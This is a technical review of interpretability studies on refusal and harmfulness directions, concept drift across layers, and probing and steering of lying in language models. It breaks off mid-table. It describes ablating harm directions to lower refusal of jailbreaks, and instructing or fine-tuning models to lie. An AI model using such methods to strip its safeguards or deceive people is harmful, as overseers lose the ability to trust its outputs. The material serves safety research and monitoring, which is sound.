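Zhao and colleagues took a harmfulness direction from the last request token and a refusal direction from the last prompt token. They report that the cosine between the two is only about 0.1 in Llama 2. Yet adding either direction to harmless requests made the models refuse, so the refusal rate alone cannot show that the two directions do different things.

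They therefore changed the task. After the request, the prompt asked whether the request could cause harm and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. If the model judged the request harmful, it would now answer with a word of agreement instead of refusal. The typical answers were as follows.

| Request | Edit | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | none | No |
| Harmless | add the harmfulness direction | Certainly |
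| Harmless | add the refusal direction | No |
| Harmful | none | Certainly |
| Harmful | subtract the harmfulness direction | No |
| Harmful | add the refusal direction | No |

The evidence for the harmfulness direction is strong because the same vector makes the model refuse plain requests and reply "Certainly" to the question. A vector that only made refusing words more likely, or only agreeing words, would not produce both responses, and it is hard to see how a vector for punctuation could.

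The refusal direction is harder to interpret. Adding it leaves the model's answer to harmless requests at "No", which Zhao and colleagues take as a sign that the model's assessment of harm has not changed. But adding it also produces "No" for harmful requests, where that answer is wrong. If the answers reflected the model's assessment, the refusal direction would be making harmful requests seem harmless, which is hard to believe. More likely, the vector just promotes "No", and the test cannot show what happens to the assessment. Swapping the answers, so that "No" meant harmful, would help to distinguish a bias towards "No" from a change in the assessment.

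In the online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader raised the related point that a model that answers "No" has answered the question, whereas a real refusal would decline to answer. The authors replied that the name "refusal direction" describes the vector's function, which is to elicit words that express refusal, and that what those words mean depends on the context. Without the instruction to choose between two words, they would expect a mixture of outright refusals and answers like "No".

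### A detector built on the harmfulness signal

If the activation at the last request token reflects harmfulness even when the model gives the wrong kind of reply, it can be used to flag harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues built a detector, Latent Guard, that classifies a request by the cluster its activation falls into. It needs no second model, since the chat model already computes the activation.

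Zhao and colleagues compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model that Meta trained to classify unsafe content. On harmful requests that use persuasion, they report 75 percent accuracy for Latent Guard with Qwen2's activations and 17.8 percent for Llama Guard. Latent Guard also did well on harmless requests that the chat model had wrongly refused. Across all the test categories, they claim only that its performance was comparable to Llama Guard's or better.

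The harmfulness signal also stayed largely the same after fine-tuning that taught a model to accept harmful instructions. This makes the signal useful for monitoring even when a model's replies have changed a great deal, but a strong signal does not guarantee a refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary more between risk categories than refusal directions do, so a detector built from one mix of requests may miss categories that the mix leaves out.

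### How the two directions compare across layers

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the cosine similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, using 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. The similarity peaks around layer 12 of 32 and is low in layers 20 to 28. The standard selection rule takes this model's refusal direction from layer 11, so the vector that researchers usually call the refusal direction comes from near the peak, where it is hardest to distinguish from the harmfulness direction.

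The cosine could be low in late layers simply because activations there increasingly reflect the next token, which is the opening of a reply at one position and usually a template marker at the other. Chua and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation. They computed a second pair of directions from the model's replies, averaging activations over the first 32 tokens. The harmfulness direction contrasts harmful replies with harmless ones, and the refusal direction contrasts refusals with harmful replies.

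At layer 12, all four directions lie close to a single axis. At layer 27, the two harmfulness directions still align with each other, as do the two refusal directions, but the harmfulness directions are nearly at right angles to the refusal directions. An average over 32 tokens depends much less on any one upcoming word, so the separation at layer 27 probably involves more than the next token. But the reply directions may partly reflect the words the model has already written.

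### Training the two signals to appear together

HARC stands for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling, a fine-tuning method that trains a model to activate both directions on harmful prompts and neither on harmless ones. Chua and colleagues choose the layers with a score that is high where the two concepts are distinct but each is consistent between prompt and reply:

score = (1 − |cos(harm, refusal)| in the prompt) × (1 − |cos(harm, refusal)| in the reply) × |cos(harm in prompt, harm in reply)| × |cos(refusal in prompt, refusal in reply)|

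For example, if the first two cosines are 0.1 and the last two are 0.8, the score is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.52. If all four are 0.9, as they might be where everything lies along one axis, the score is below 0.01. The method trains on the four best layers, which were 25 to 28 in Llama-3.1-8B and 21 to 24 in Qwen2.5-7B. The score varies with normalized depth in much the same way in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model as in the smaller one.

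At each chosen layer, let p_harm be the cosine between the activation at the last request token and the harmfulness direction, and p_ref the cosine between the activation at a post-instruction token and the refusal direction. For a harmful prompt, the loss is

max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

so training pushes each cosine up until it reaches the margin m. For a harmless prompt, the loss is max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref), which pushes positive cosines down to zero. The same terms apply to the replies. Two further terms train the model to write refusals to harmful requests and keep its predictions on harmless ones close to the original model's. The method recalculates the directions every 200 steps, because training gradually changes them.

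The table gives percentages before and after this training, with ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples for comparison. The rate of harmful answers is averaged over four sets of adversarial prompts. The rate of wrongful refusals is measured on XSTest, a benchmark of safe requests.

| Model | Training | Harmful answers | Wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | none | 43.0 | 10.9 |
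| Llama-3.1-8B | ordinary fine-tuning | 15.7 | 23.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HARC | 9.2 | 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | none | 63.2 | 9.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ordinary fine-tuning | 25.7 | 33.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HARC | 13.3 | 2.6 |

HARC hardly changed average scores on five capability benchmarks, which went from 66.8 to 67.0 percent for Llama and from 71.4 to 71.7 percent for Qwen. On CoCoNot, a second benchmark of wrongful refusals, the Llama model's rate rose slightly, from 7.4 to 8.1 percent.

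Some of the gain over ordinary fine-tuning may come from the term that keeps predictions on harmless prompts close to the original, rather than from the coupling. The comparison method lacks this term, which alone could prevent many wrongful refusals. Chua and colleagues also trained versions that used only the prompt or only the reply. These cut harmful answers about as much as the full method, but the full method had the fewest wrongful refusals, which suggests that using both positions helps.

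HARC's loss raises two cosines separately, and another term trains the refusal text directly. Despite the method's name, nothing in the loss makes refusal depend on harmfulness. After training, the cosine between the two directions rose in the trained layers and stayed higher in the layers after them, but barely changed in earlier layers. HARC thus shows that training on late layers can improve refusals, but not how the original model gets from the harmfulness signal to the refusal signal. The method also needs an existing harmfulness signal, and it helps least on prompts that activate neither direction.

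### Which parts of a layer add the refusal signal

Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, examined what each attention block and each MLP adds to the residual stream in 18 pairs of base and post-trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. In all 36 models, harmful and harmless prompts were easier to separate with probes on the attention outputs than with probes on the MLP outputs, and the gap was largest in early layers. Adding the attention output to the residual stream also made the prompts easier to separate there, again mostly in early layers, while adding the MLP output made little difference or made them slightly harder to separate.

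To measure refusal, Weng and colleagues passed the residual stream at each layer through the model's output stage and compared the scores of refusing and complying words:

refusal evidence = log Σ exp(logits of refusing words) − log Σ exp(logits of complying words)

A block "writes" the change it makes to refusal evidence. Suppose an MLP raises refusal evidence from −1 to 2 on harmful prompts and from −1 to 0 on harmless ones. It writes 3 on harmful prompts and 1 on harmless ones, so its harm-selective writing is the difference, 2.

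MLPs did more harm-selective writing than attention, summed over layers, in all 18 post-trained models. Post-training increased the MLP total in every pair of base and post-trained models, but the probes did not become systematically more accurate, so the ability to distinguish harmful prompts seems to exist before a model learns to refuse them. The final quarter of the layers accounted for a median of 23 percent of the positive MLP writing in base models and 64 percent after post-training. When Weng and colleagues gave both models in six pairs the same input, the increase in strength remained, though the distribution across layers varied.

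Like the refusal metric, this measure counts support for particular words, so it somewhat favours late layers. The layers in the last quarter may write strongly because they produce the wording of a refusal that earlier layers have largely determined.

### Whether harm comes first and refusal later

The model processes prompt tokens in parallel, so layer 10 at the last request token and layer 10 at the last prompt token, a few tokens later, belong to the same stage of the computation. The difference in position therefore doesn't show that the model first judges the request and then decides to refuse it. Token order does mean that the harmfulness signal at the end of the request cannot come from the refusal signal at the end of the prompt. The refusal signal need not come from the harmfulness signal either, since attention can also fetch the words of the request directly.

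Steering gives better evidence of dependence. Adding the harmfulness direction leads to refusal, so the model's representation of harmfulness can affect whether it refuses. It is unclear whether the refusal direction can also affect judgments of harmfulness, because of the problem with "No" in the test of that direction.

The most direct evidence for an order across layers is an intervention by Weng and colleagues at the last token before the reply. Using matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, they replaced one prompt's attention outputs in a group of layers with the other's, which shifted refusal evidence towards the other prompt's value. They then repeated the replacement while resetting the MLP outputs in some later layers to their original values. If the shift depends on those MLPs, resetting them should remove it. As a control, they reset the attention outputs in the same later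 layers instead. The table gives results on 50 pairs that they had not used to choose the layers.

| Model | Attention replaced | Later layers reset | Shift removed by resetting MLPs | Shift removed by resetting attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10–17 | 22–23 | 26.5% | −15.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 16–19 | 20–23 | 79.4% | −34.6% |
| Gemma4-12B | 24–28 | 32–35 | 82.8% | 19.2% |

A negative number means the reset made the shift larger. In a related run with 100 pairs, Gemma4-12B refused 14 of the harmless requests normally, 58 after the attention replacement, and 16 when the later MLPs were also reset. In Qwen3.5-9B, the number of refusals stayed at 29 after the replacement, and resetting the MLPs removed at most a fifth of the replacement's effect on refusal evidence.

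In three of the four models, then, much of the effect of earlier attention on refusal passes through later MLPs. The choice of MLPs made little difference in Gemma4-12B, where resetting a random set of later MLPs removed 74 to 84 percent of the shift, compared with 82 to 87 percent for the selected set. It made more difference in Qwen3-8B, where the random set removed about 30 percent and the selected set removed 65 to 69 percent.

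The experiment does not show that the earlier signal is harmfulness. Weng and colleagues replaced whole attention outputs, which carry everything that differs between the two prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, they did this at layers 10 to 17, which include layer 11, the source of the standard refusal direction, so the replacement outputs may have already contained a refusal signal. To test whether the earlier signal is harmfulness, a researcher could change only the harmfulness component at the last request token, hold the other routes from the request fixed, and measure the refusal signal at the last prompt token at each layer.

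## Self-harm text: how one concept's direction changes from early to late layers

In Llama-3.1-8B, the harmfulness and refusal directions are close together at layer 12 but almost at right angles by layer 27, so at least one must turn between those layers. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026), in *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, tracked such a turn for a single concept by computing a self-harm direction at every layer of four small chat models and comparing the directions across layers. They did not steer the models, so evidence on whether a vector still works at a different layer comes from other experiments.

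### One direction per layer

The texts are social media posts rather than requests, so the contrast is in their topic, not in whether the model should refuse. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros took 400 posts from X-Sensitive, a collection labelled for six kinds of sensitive content. Half are self-harm posts and half have none of the six labels. They took another 600 posts from SH-Detection, half about self-harm and half about other topics.

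At each layer, they scale the difference-in-means vector at the last token to length 1:

u(l) = r(l) / ‖r(l)‖

A post's score is the dot product of its activation with u(l). The raw gap between the two groups' mean scores varies with the scale of the activations, from 3.1 for Llama 3.2-1B on X-Sensitive to 6,767 for Gemma-3-4B on SH-Detection. To compare models, Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros use Cohen's d, which is the same quantity as d′. Cohen's d is almost equal in these two cases, at 1.26 and 1.18.

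### How far the direction turns

The table gives average cosines between directions from neighbouring layers ("adjacent") and between directions from the first third and the last third of the network ("early–late").

| Model | Layers | Dimensions | X-Sensitive, adjacent | X-Sensitive, early–late | SH-Detection, adjacent | SH-Detection, early–late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28 | 1,024 | 0.89 | 0.29 | 0.91 | 0.38 |
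| Llama 3.2-1B | 16 | 2,048 | 0.76 | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 28 | 3,072 | 0.86 | 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 2,560 | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.92 | 0.14 |

The self-harm direction turns by roughly 23 to 41 degrees from one layer to the next, and early and late directions are 68 to 82 degrees apart. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros call them nearly orthogonal, but their cosines are well above the 0.02 or 0.03 typical of random directions in these models, so the late direction retains part of the early one. Llama 3.2-1B has the largest turn per layer and the fewest layers, and its early and late directions are about as far apart as those of the 3B model.

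If the direction turned in a fresh random way at every layer, the cosine between two distant layers would be about the product of the cosines between adjacent layers along the way. For Llama 3.2-3B on SH-Detection, the cosine between adjacent layers is 0.88. The middle of the first third of the layers is about 19 layers from the middle of the last third, so the predicted cosine between them is 0.09. The measured average is 0.27.

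The difference vector can change direction while keeping its early component, because layers add to the residual stream. Suppose the vector has length 1 and the next layer adds a component of length 0.54 at right angles to it. The new vector has length 1.14 and a cosine of 0.88 with the old one. After many such steps, the early component still has its full length but is a small part of a much longer vector. Layers can also cancel earlier components, and the cosines alone don't show whether the early component was cancelled or outweighed.

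The direction does not always change gradually across layers. In Gemma-3-4B, directions from layers 5 to 8 have cosine similarities near or below zero with those from other layers, particularly on SH-Detection.

### Whether the turn belongs to the concept

Each layer's direction is estimated separately, so noise alone could make two layers look different. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) measured this noise by splitting each concept's prompts in half and computing a direction from each half at the same layer. The two directions had an average cosine of 0.97 in seven models, but only 0.76 in an eighth, Gemma-2-2B.

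He then compared directions across layers for 17 concepts, including deception and urgency, in 29 base models. He divided each network into regions around the local peaks in separation and compared the direction at the start of each region with the one at its end. The average cosine between the two was 0.285. The noise estimate comes from the layer where separation peaks, and direction estimates at the start of a region are probably noisier, but noise is unlikely to account for such a large gap.

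The self-harm direction does change across layers, but the change may have little to do with self-harm. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, computed vectors for mathematical concepts in four models and, as a control, for "pseudo-concepts", each built from 90 texts picked at random. Real concepts and pseudo-concepts both had cosines of 0.88 to 0.90 between adjacent layers, so the drift seems to come from how layers transform the residual stream in general. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros, who describe self-harm as being re-represented with depth, had no such control, so their cosines don't show that the change is specific to this concept.

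Much of the change between layers in Gangloff's models is also common to all the concepts. He fitted a single linear map between two layers on 75 percent of the concepts and used it to predict the remaining concepts' vectors. For layers four apart, the predicted vectors had cosine similarities of 0.79 to 0.91 with the actual vectors, compared with 0.58 to 0.79 for vectors carried over unchanged. Because he used the same texts at every layer, shared sampling noise may make the map look somewhat better than it is.

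Some vectors change direction across layers faster than others. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, built steering vectors for risk-taking in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The absolute cosine between a vector and its counterpart was about 0.5 two layers away and near chance eight layers away. For one vector, it was still 0.4 to 0.5 at 14 to 16 layers. That vector averages activations over the model's own responses, while most of the others come from the final prompt token. Kocielnik and colleagues do not test whether this difference explains the slower change.

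*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports another exception. Its vectors concern whether a model's written reasoning reflects what led to its answer. In Gemma-3 12B, three vectors from prompts with different cues had pairwise cosine similarities of 0.49 to 0.82, although they came from layers as far apart as 12 and 41. In a comparison across datasets, a vector from layer 3 aligned with none of the others. Early layers may therefore be the least reliable source for a vector meant to be used elsewhere.

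### Adding a vector at a different layer

If a researcher takes a vector of length 1 from an early layer and adds it at a late layer, where its cosine with the local direction is 0.27, its component along the local direction has length 0.27 and its component at right angles has length 0.96. The vector would have to be 3.7 times as long for its component along the local direction to have length 1. Its component at right angles would then have length 3.6, with unknown effects on the text. Adding the vector at the layer it came from avoids this problem, because later layers then transform it along with everything else in the stream.

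Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros conclude that a direction from an early layer does not transfer to late layers. Their cosine similarities make this plausible, but the calculation relies on the assumption that the difference vector at each layer is the one that controls behaviour there, and only steering can show whether it is.

An early direct test gave a more favourable result. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) took vectors for several behaviours from layer 13 of a Llama 2 chat model and added them at other layers. The vectors still worked, and at some earlier layers they worked better than at layer 13. The effect dropped steeply around layer 17. The paper concludes that the direction is general rather than specific to one layer, but that the model may have already used the relevant information by the later layers.

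Activations have smaller norms in early layers, which could explain why steering has stronger effects there, but not why the effect drops steeply at one point. A mismatch between the layer 13 vector and the concept's direction in later layers might contribute to the drop, and so might steering after the answer is already determined. Adding layer 17's own vector at layer 17 would help distinguish these explanations. If that vector works there and the layer 13 vector does not, the mismatch is the cause.

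It is safer to compute a new vector for each layer to be steered. Averaging vectors across layers is risky for the same reason. Kocielnik and colleagues found that cosines between different steering vectors changed by a factor of about eight depending on whether they compared the vectors within each layer or averaged them over layers first. Another option may be to convert a vector with Gangloff's shared map before moving it, but he tested only how well the map predicts other vectors, not whether it works for steering.

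### Separation at layer 14 and probe performance at layer 27

Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros also trained a probe at each layer. They evaluated each probe by ROC-AUC, the probability that it scores a random self-harm post higher than a random control post, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In every model and on both collections, the best probe came from the last layer or the one before it.

Separation along the difference-in-means direction can peak much earlier than probe performance. In Llama 3.2-3B on SH-Detection, Cohen's d is highest at layer 14, at 2.20, while the probe keeps improving until layer 27, where d is 2.08.

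Both can be true because d measures separation only along the difference-in-means vector, whereas a probe can weight each dimension differently. Imagine a layer with two features that vary independently within each group. The group means differ by 3 on the first feature, which has a spread of 1, and by 4 on the second, which has a spread of 3. The difference-in-means vector is therefore (3, 4), which has length 5 and gives more weight to the noisier feature. The spread along this vector is 2.47, so d is about 2.0. A probe that ignored the noisier feature would have a separation of 3, and the best weighting of both features gives 3.3. So a model can add useful information in late layers while d stays level or falls.

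If scores along the direction are normally distributed within each group, d implies a ROC-AUC of Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table compares this value with the probe's actual ROC-AUC at each model's best probe layer.

| Model | Collection | Cohen's d | ROC-AUC implied by d | ROC-AUC of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | X-Sensitive | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
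| Llama 3.2-1B | X-Sensitive | 1.26 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | X-Sensitive | 1.14 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Gemma-3-4B | X-Sensitive | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | SH-Detection | 2.03 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | SH-Detection | 2.06 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | SH-Detection | 2.08 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Gemma-3-4B | SH-Detection | 1.18 | 0.80 | 0.97 |

In the Qwen and Llama models, the single direction captures most of the signal the probe detects. Gemma's probes are among the best, but its separation along the direction is the lowest on both collections. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros suggest that Gemma spreads the self-harm signal over many dimensions. If so, a single steering vector might capture little of it, though nobody has tested this.

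The peak at layer 14 may be noise. With 300 posts in each group, a d of this size has a standard error of about 0.1, and the difference between 2.20 and 2.08 is hardly larger, so separation along the direction may be flat from the middle of the network onwards. The d values may also be too high. The probes were scored by cross-validation, but the study describes no such step for d. Scoring a direction on the same posts that define it inflates d, which could be why Qwen's d on X-Sensitive implies a higher ROC-AUC than its probe achieved.

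The direction can also still be turning where separation is high, as Henry notes in a companion paper, *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026). He used ablation to test whether waiting for the direction to settle is a good rule for choosing a layer. He removed the concept's direction either just after each region or at its separation peak, then measured how much separation was left at the final layer. Removal after the region worked better in 341 of 493 combinations of model and concept. But it beat removal at other layers of similar depth in only 263, which is no better than chance, so the advantage over the peak came from ablating later rather than from the direction having settled.

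### Harmful intent from layer 8 to layer 32

Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, report a pattern that looks more like one signal growing than a direction changing. They sampled 500 harmful and benign prompts from WildGuardMix, a moderation dataset, and projected the last token's activation onto a harm direction at every layer of four models. The harmful prompts' mean projection rose steadily from layer 8 to layer 32, while the benign prompts' mean stayed within one standard deviation of zero.

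Each layer has its own direction. Mohammad and Bayazıt use linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which adjusts the difference in means so that dimensions with a lot of variation within each group count for less. The projection at layer l is

p(l) = h(l) · v(l) / (‖h(l)‖ ‖v(l)‖)

where v(l) is that layer's LDA direction. With one fixed direction from a late layer, rotation alone could produce a rising curve, because early activations would differ mostly along other directions. Separate directions rule this out, but the rise then doesn't show that any one feature grows with depth. Mohammad and Bayazıt call their directions stable, with cosines above 0.97, but those cosines compare estimates for the same layer from different, heavily overlapping samples.

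Growing activation norms cannot directly produce the rise either, because p(l) is a cosine and stays the same if the activation doubles in length. When activations in the two groups have similar lengths, the gap between their mean projections is approximately

cos(v, r) × ‖r‖ / ‖h‖

which is the relative norm of the difference-in-means vector times its cosine with the LDA direction. For the gap to widen, the difference must grow faster than the activations, or the LDA direction must line up better with it. The published curves do not separate these two causes.

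The projection rises more steadily on average than it does for single prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, it increases in 83 percent of layer-to-layer steps for jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training), 79 percent for direct harmful requests, 58 percent for social stereotypes and 49 percent for benign prompts. It first passes a high threshold at about layer 7 for jailbreaks and layer 14 for direct requests. Mohammad and Bayazıt attribute the jailbreak pattern to the gradual way these prompts reveal their intent. But the last token can attend to the whole prompt from the first layer on, so intent revealed later in the prompt doesn't have to appear in later layers. The early crossing for jailbreaks may partly reflect their unusual style.

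The harm direction also accounts for only part of the detector's performance. On OLMo2-7B, a detector using the whole curve reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, out of 100) of 89.3, compared with 87.8 using only the last layer's projection. When a random direction replaced the harm direction at each layer, the whole-curve detector still scored 79.9.

Mohammad and Bayazıt also tested whether the directions affect the models' behaviour. They removed a single layer's harm direction at that layer and measured the refusal rate on 200 jailbreaks that the models would normally refuse.

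| Layer where the direction is removed | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 93.0% |
| 4 | 89.0% | 90.5% |
| Steepest rise, typically 14 to 18 | 61.0% | 58.5% |
| 30 | 88.0% | 86.5% |

Removing the direction had by far the largest effect in the middle of the network, where the projection rises fastest, and little effect at layer 30, where the mean projection is near its maximum. Few layers remain after layer 30 for the change to affect, and the signal may already have spread to other directions in earlier layers. The replies were only 50 tokens long, and there was no control with a random direction.

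## Honest and dishonest answers: where the difference appears

Researchers broadly agree on what separates a harmful request from a harmless one, but they use the word "honesty" for at least three different contrasts.

| Contrast | What differs | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | whether a statement is true or false | the instruction and the model |
| Instruction | whether the prompt tells the model to be honest or to lie | the statement and the model |
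| Training | the weights, after fine-tuning on correct or incorrect answers | the original model and the questions |

*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes truthfulness from honesty. A model is truthful if it avoids false statements and honest if its statements match its internal beliefs, so a model that repeats a misconception it believes is honest but not truthful. The truth contrast concerns truthfulness, while the instruction contrast comes closer to honesty, provided the model represents the right answer. The training contrast may involve neither, because a model trained on wrong answers may no longer represent the right ones.

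### Why the layer profiles can differ

Suppose a model has to say whether a statement is true or false. Let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let s be 1 for an instruction to be honest and −1 for an instruction to lie. An obedient model answers "True" when ts = 1 and "False" when ts = −1. A simplified description of its activation at one layer is

h = t·u + s·v + ts·w + everything else

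where u carries the truth of the statement, v the instruction and w the upcoming answer. With equal numbers of true and false statements, the difference-in-means vectors are

- true minus false, under an honest instruction: 2(u + w)
- true minus false, under a lying instruction: 2(u − w)
- honest minus lying instruction: 2v

A "truth" vector computed from honest runs may partly or wholly represent the answer the model is about to give. The instruction vector represents neither the truth nor the answer.

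The components can also appear at different layers. The instruction can appear as soon as attention copies it from earlier tokens. The model must recall a fact to represent whether the statement is true, and it needs both the instruction and the truth of the statement to produce the answer.

Fine-tuning one model on correct answers and another on incorrect answers gives each its own u, v, w and "everything else". Their activations can differ from the first layers onwards, even on text unrelated to honesty.

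### Honesty by layer and token in 2023

Zou and colleagues instructed a model to be honest or dishonest, put true statements into its reply, and recorded activations at every token of the reply. The principal component of the differences between paired activations classified new examples with over 90 percent accuracy.

Zou and colleagues applied these vectors, one per layer, to the first 40 tokens of two replies by Vicuna-33B-Uncensored, an open chat model. Nobody had told the model to lie, but both situations gave it a reason to. It admitted copying homework in one reply and denied killing someone in the other, and the scores across layers and tokens showed more dishonesty in the denial. To build a lie detector, they summed the scores over the middle 20 layers, where the vectors detected dishonesty best. The detector also reacted when the model only discussed the consequences of lying, so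 it was partly detecting the topic of lying.

Adding honesty vectors to the activations of Llama-2-13B-Chat raised its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, from 35.9 to 42.4 percent. Computing a new vector for each question, from an honest and a dishonest version of the prompt, raised accuracy to 54.0 percent. These results do not show how the effect varies across layers.

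In a related experiment on utility (how desirable a situation is), the direction from logistic regression classified most accurately but barely changed the model's output. The difference-in-means vector classified well and also changed the output effectively. Most deception probes use logistic regression, so they may also find directions that classify accurately but have little effect on output.

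### Telling Llama-2-70B-Chat to lie

In *Localizing Lying in Llama*, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) looked for the layers that turn a known truth into a false answer. They gave Llama-2-70B-Chat, which has 80 layers, true–false questions on topics such as cities and chemical elements. To keep the questions easy, they used only statements that the 7-billion-parameter version judged correctly with a probability above 85 percent.

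Each prompt combined a system prompt, a question and the opening words of the reply. The honest system prompt was the standard one for Llama 2. The lying ones ranged from a long description of a deceitful AI to a single sentence asking for an inaccurate answer. Without the opening words, the model prompted to lie tended to output "False" immediately but to put filler before "True", which biased measurements of the next token. With an opening such as "The statement is definitely", the best honest prompts gave over 95 percent correct answers and the best lying prompts often gave under 5 percent. Guessing would give about 50 percent, so the lying model must have used information about which statements were true to get so many wrong.

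Campbell and colleagues then trained probes on the outputs of single attention heads at the last token to predict whether a statement was true. They trained probes on honest runs and tested them on lying runs, and vice versa. In the early and middle layers, many probes transferred well, with accuracies of up to about 90 percent. After about layer 23, the accuracy of many probes fell to as low as 10 percent, and the probes trained on honest runs and those trained on lying runs pointed in nearly opposite directions.

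Campbell and colleagues propose that the reversal occurs because the model estimates the truth and then negates its estimate around layers 19 to 23. But in the equation for h, the same reversal occurs if w becomes larger than u. Suppose u and w are at right angles. If their lengths are 3 and 1, the cosine between the honest and lying truth vectors is (9 − 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.8. If the lengths are 1 and 3, the cosine is −0.8, although u has not changed sign. The late probes may simply be detecting the upcoming answer, a possibility that Campbell and colleagues also leave open.

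### Copying activations from an honest run into a lying run

Patching means replacing some activations in one run with those from another and letting the model continue. Campbell and colleagues stored the attention heads' outputs from an honest run and copied them into a lying run, five layers at a time, at the last 25 tokens. Patching layers 19 to 23 had the largest effect, raising the share of correct answers from 2 to 63 percent.

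To narrow this down, they left one head at a time out of the patch and kept the heads whose absence lowered accuracy. Patching only these 46 heads, 0.9 percent of the model's heads, gave 83 percent correct answers on scientific facts. Accuracy on questions about inventions reached only 40 percent, compared with 81 percent in honest runs. With a different lying prompt, patching the same heads restored accuracy to between 89 and 99 percent on all six topics. Patching from a lying run into an honest one made the model lie, with 19.5 percent correct answers on scientific facts.

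The effect also depended on how many tokens they patched. The table gives accuracy on scientific facts for the 46 heads.

| Final tokens patched | Correct answers in the lying run |
|---|---|
| None | 4.4% |
| 1 | 8.8% |
| 5 | 35.2% |
| 10 | 35.2% |
| 15 | 70.4% |
| 20 | 81.1% |
| 25 | 83.0% |

The last token is a good place to measure the difference between honest and dishonest answers. Patching only that token is a poor way to change the difference, because later layers can still receive the effects of the lying instruction from earlier tokens.

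The critical layers come well before the layers that contribute most directly to the answer. Attention outputs before layer 40 contributed almost nothing directly to the difference between the logits of "True" and "False", and layers 45 to 75 contributed most of it. The patch therefore acts on processing that happens before the model selects the answer's wording.

It is less clear that this is specific to lying, since intervening on whole head outputs is as unselective as replacing attention outputs, as Weng and colleagues did. For the same model, Arditi and colleagues selected a refusal direction from layer 21, which is inside the critical range, so these layers may combine instructions with content for many purposes.

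### Two contrasts in Llama-3.1-8B

In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025), Long, Fu and colleagues measured both the truth contrast and the instruction contrast in one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They plotted activations for statements about cities along the two main axes of variation. True and false statements begin to separate at layer 8, are almost fully separated by layer 14, and stay apart until the last layer.

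For the instruction contrast, the features came from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. The average features under honest and deceptive instructions differed most in layers 10 to 16. When the statements were more varied, the true and false ones no longer separated along the two main axes, but the shift between instructions remained. The two profiles are only roughly comparable because they use different measures.

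Long and colleagues also predicted the model's answer with probes under every instruction, and they conclude that the factual signal persists when the model is told to lie. The probes cannot establish this because each instruction had its own probe. Under a lying instruction, the vector 2(u − w) would still separate the statements even if u were zero.

In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) asked the same model factual questions, such as what the capital of Australia is, and told it to lie. At the template tokens before the reply, projecting the intermediate activations onto the vocabulary already gave candidate lies such as "Sydney". The researchers then set the outputs of different components to zero and scored how well the model still lied.

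Zeroing MLPs at the template tokens in roughly the first 15 layers often made the model answer truthfully. Blocking these tokens' attention to the subject of the question had the most effect around layer 10, and blocking their attention to words such as "lie" had the most effect around layers 11 and 12. The last token seemed to collect the result around layer 13. The same interventions on truthful answers did not produce this pattern.

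Lying is easiest to detect from activations after most of the layers where intervention prevents it. Projections onto each layer's lying direction were small in layers 0 to 10, varied widely in layers 10 to 15 and stayed high from layer 15 to the last layer. Mohammad and Bayazıt found a similar pattern for the harm direction.

Adding an honesty vector at layers 10 to 15 raised the share of honest answers from 20 to 60 percent, even though the model was still prompted to lie. Adding the opposite vector lowered the share to 0 percent. Huan and colleagues chose these layers based on the earlier tests, so the result confirms that steering works there but does not show that it would fail at later layers.

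### Models trained to give wrong answers

Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, compared "honest" and "dishonest" variants of models in five architectures with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters. The honest variant of each model was fine-tuned on correct answers to TruthfulQA questions, and the dishonest variant on plausible but wrong ones. Both used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

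Zolfaghari averaged each layer's activations over all tokens of a text (mean pooling) and trained probes to tell the two conditions apart. The table gives the best probe's ROC-AUC on TruthfulQA, on exam questions from MMLU, and on TruthfulQA questions with some words replaced. Ranges cover three training runs.

| Model | Best layer | TruthfulQA | Before fine-tuning | MMLU | Reworded questions |
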